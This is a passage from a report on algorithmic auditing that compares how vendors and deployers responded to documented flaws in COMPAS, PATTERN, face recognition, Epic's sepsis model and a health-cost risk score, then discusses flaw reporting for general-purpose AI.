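| COMPAS, racial gap in false positives | Yes, rejected it | No public record of a change | – | – | – |
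| PATTERN, scoring errors | Yes | Yes, by 2022 | Yes | Yes, by the department's consultants | Not known |
| PATTERN, racial differences | Yes | Only the cut points | Yes | No, differences remain | Not known |
| Gender Shades | IBM and Microsoft did | Yes, all three products | Not measured; products ran in the cloud | Yes | Not known |
| British police searches | Yes | Yes, according to Cognitec | No | None published | Not known |
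| Moleanalyzer pro, ink marks | Not publicly | A warning and a heatmap | Heatmap only online | None published | Not known |
| Epic's sepsis model | Yes, disputed it | Yes, in 2022 | Fewer than half by 2025 | Yes | Not known for the new model |

Northpointe stopped at the second question, while Epic built a better product but its customers were slow to install it. No single factor is likely to explain both outcomes, because a factor that affects the vendor's decision may have no influence on the hospital or police force that uses the product.

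### Access and publicity

Outsiders struggle to prove that a product is faulty if they cannot test it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how much ordinary users can do when testing is easy. Twitter used an algorithm to crop large pictures, and users noticed that it tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. They posted test pictures and built on one another's results. Twitter said it had tested the service for bias before launch, but its tests had missed the problem. According to Johnson and colleagues, the company immediately promised to work on it and later stopped using the algorithm to crop users' pictures.

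Critics sometimes found ways to test even the systems that were hard to test, but this took far more work than posting a photograph. To estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect each patient's care in Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers asked home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients.

But access did not reliably lead to a fix. ProPublica had thousands of COMPAS scores and the dermatologists in Heidelberg had Moleanalyzer pro itself, yet neither vendor seems to have corrected its product. Access to the developers' code, which outsiders rarely get, was the most productive. It let the PATTERN reviewers find mistakes that nobody could have seen from the published points. Good access seems to matter most for finding errors and checking repairs.

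Publicity got a quick response in two cases. Oregon's human services department decided to stop using an algorithm that screened reports of child abuse two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it, though a US senator had also contacted the department in the meantime. Zoom, whose virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, answered complaints on Twitter only after one of them spread widely.

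Publicity does not always lead to a fix. Few findings about an algorithm have had more coverage than those about COMPAS, but they were not acted on. There is also no sign that the British police restored their higher match threshold after journalists reported that they had dropped it. Some flaws are fixed without publicity, as when the Department of Justice corrected PATTERN's misprints because its own reviewers reported them. Johnson and colleagues cannot determine how much publicity matters, because they needed well-documented cases and so left out most of the findings that the press ignored.

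### Agreement about the error

Vendors found it easiest to act on errors that nobody could defend. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii did not defend their software's mislabelling of women as men. Northpointe, however, had a reasonable defence, because a higher-risk label from its software meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

PATTERN provides the best comparison because the law, the department and the reviewers were the same for both kinds of error. The department corrected the misprints and the faulty weights but did not remove the racial differences, which would have required it to add or subtract points openly by race. However, a misprint is also much easier to correct than a racial difference, and this case cannot separate the two explanations.

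Agreement with a finding was neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to act on it. Epic disputed the Michigan study, largely over the definition of sepsis, but then adopted a clinical definition in its next model. Nobody seems to have disputed that FotoFinder's software was wrong to treat violet pen marks as evidence of cancer, but there is no sign that the company has corrected it.

### What a remedy costs, and who pays

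The easiest fixes did not always last. The British police's higher match threshold was the easiest to put in place, but it lasted only about a month because forces were getting far fewer leads. Epic released its replacement even though it took about 18 months to build.

What users lose from a fix therefore seems to matter more than its price, because users who lose something have a reason to undo it. The repairs to face software did not reduce its accuracy for customers, whereas the higher threshold hindered investigations.

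Organisations have less reason to act on a flaw when somebody else suffers from the error. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than algorithms that organisations used on other people, who might not know that an algorithm was involved. One of the quickest cases was Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity. After a user posted its harmful advice on Instagram, a senior manager accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after an outcry, and the charity soon abandoned the chatbot. A person falsely matched in a police search usually does not know that the search took place, and cannot post evidence of the error as Tessa's user did.

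The sepsis model was an intermediate case. Nurses and doctors dealt with its false alarms every day, and some hospitals turned the alerts off. The sepsis cases it missed did more harm to patients but were much harder for staff to see.

Gender Shades does not fit this explanation. Vendors sold face software to app developers and other companies, so the women it mislabelled had no contract to cancel. The vendors still fixed the software, perhaps because a more accurate product is easier to sell. The explanation also does not account for the many organisations that kept Epic's first model even though it caused trouble for their own staff.

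The difficulty of switching systems helps explain that second puzzle. Johnson and colleagues found that a stand-alone product such as a chatbot was much easier to abandon than an algorithm that other processes depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people. Hospitals also faced far more work to install Epic's new model than Microsoft's customers did to get its corrected face software. Wisconsin's prison and probation staff use COMPAS to set supervision and assign treatment, so dropping it would mean replacing several procedures at once.

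This factor explains deployers' behaviour better than vendors'. Northpointe could have revised its score without requiring Wisconsin to stop using it. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to plan and budget for a replacement before they adopt an algorithm. A hospital or court that did so could more easily act on a finding even if the vendor would not.

### Competitors and compulsion

Raji and Buolamwini argued that Gender Shades worked partly because it named several competitors at once. This is hard to test because no other case involved a group of named rivals. Epic replaced its model even though the Michigan study named no other company.

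Competition can also lead to action by letting the buyer switch suppliers. The Home Office could decide to replace Cognitec's program only because a rival existed, though police forces were still waiting for the new program in November 2026.

Legal authority produced some changes that probably would not have happened otherwise, such as the published reviews of PATTERN and Detroit's new rules on face recognition. But institutions with the power to order a change do not always use it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have barred the use of COMPAS in sentencing, but it required warnings instead.

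Courts are also slow and expensive. In the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, abandonment through the courts or existing agencies took much longer than a voluntary decision, often several years. After an algorithm cut people's care in Idaho, their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. Owners dropped most of the abandoned algorithms voluntarily. Johnson and colleagues suggest that legislatures could act faster by banning particular uses outright than by leaving courts to apply older laws.

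Lawsuits tend to place obligations on the deployer rather than the vendor. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut. InterRAI, which had developed the algorithm, did not have to contribute and could keep supplying it elsewhere. Detroit's settlement likewise required nothing of the software's vendor. This can be fair, because a deployer may misuse a sound product, but it gives the vendor little reason to fix a faulty one for its other customers.

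Epic and Microsoft improved their products although no one ordered them to, so compulsion is not essential. Compulsion seems to matter most when the vendor can defend the error, or when the people harmed have no other way to influence the buyer.

### A further case: costs as a stand-in for illness

A health care score can serve as a check on these comparisons, because none of them relied on it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial product that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

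Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

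The score did not use race. Its maker had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. They do on average, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of poorer access to care and because of how the health system treats them. A perfectly accurate forecast of costs would therefore rank a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick white one.

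To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

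| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model that predicts illness selects almost twice as many Black patients as one that predicts total costs, but it is worse at finding expensive patients. A health system that mainly wants to save money therefore has some reason to prefer predicting costs. The 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a new model could achieve than the 46.5%, which assumes exact knowledge of how sick everyone is.

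After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

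That figure comes from an experiment on stored records. The researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better version and hoped it would reach customers in a later round of development. In 2019, the vendor had replied and begun work on the product, but this work would count as a fix only if the new version reached health systems and reduced the gap in how they chose patients.

The heads of New York's financial services and health departments told Optum, the business responsible for the algorithm at the insurance group UnitedHealth, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth, and quotes a letter in which they called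 the results unlawful in New York, whether or not anyone had intended them.

The company had started cooperating before the study came out, so neither the press nor the regulators can explain that first step. Competition cannot explain it either. The study did not name the manufacturer, and the patients who lost out were not the buyers. Rivals also probably had the same flaw, since a Society of Actuaries comparison had judged ten widely used products, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

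Two of the other factors fit much better. The remedy was technically simple, since the company could keep its data and method and change only what the model predicted. The two sides also agreed on what the score was for. The manufacturer could have defended itself as Northpointe did, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which made the score fair as a forecast of costs. But the score's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and the hospital's records showed directly that it was missing them. COMPAS has a similar weakness, because it predicts arrests, while judges care about crimes. However, nobody has a record of all the crimes defendants commit, so critics cannot offer Northpointe a better target to predict.

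Obermeyer and colleagues' unusual access also mattered. They had the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health, and they knew what the score had been trained to predict. They could therefore tell the company why the error arose as well as how large it was. Auditors who can only submit photographs and count mistakes have to leave finding the cause to the vendor.

### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

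Each of these products does one job, but general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, do so many that their developers cannot test every use. Developers can miss flaws even in narrower products. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for pictures, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

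Users will find many such flaws first, so it matters how they can report them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes that protect well-meaning researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone it concerns. Their 2026 proposal, *FLARE-AI*, develops the idea of a standard report. Companies have adopted at most part of this. Reporting forms exist, but most leave out details that developers need.

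These proposals would change some of the factors more than others. Legal protection would improve access, because researchers could test a product without fearing a lawsuit. A report that records the exact version would make a re-audit easier. A shared system could recreate some of the pressure that Gender Shades put on competitors, because developers who receive the same report would each know that the others may act on it.

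Corrections are already easy to install in models that run on the developer's own computers, as they were in Microsoft's face software. They are harder to install in models that users have downloaded, because the developer cannot update those copies. A hospital that has built a general-purpose model into its records system may also have to repeat its own tests after every update, and could delay updates for the same reasons that hospitals delayed Epic's.

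A better form would not give anyone the power to order a repair. The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk uses such as medical devices, policing and hiring. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the Act requires technical documentation and logs of what a system did, and that independent bodies must check some systems before they go on sale. These records could help officials investigate a reported flaw, but the duty to keep them does not by itself give journalists or university researchers access.

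Disagreement about the right answer would be the hardest factor to change. A developer can hardly defend a chatbot that invents a court case, but if users complain of political bias, the developer may reply that the answers are balanced. A complete report with the correct version number will not settle that dispute.
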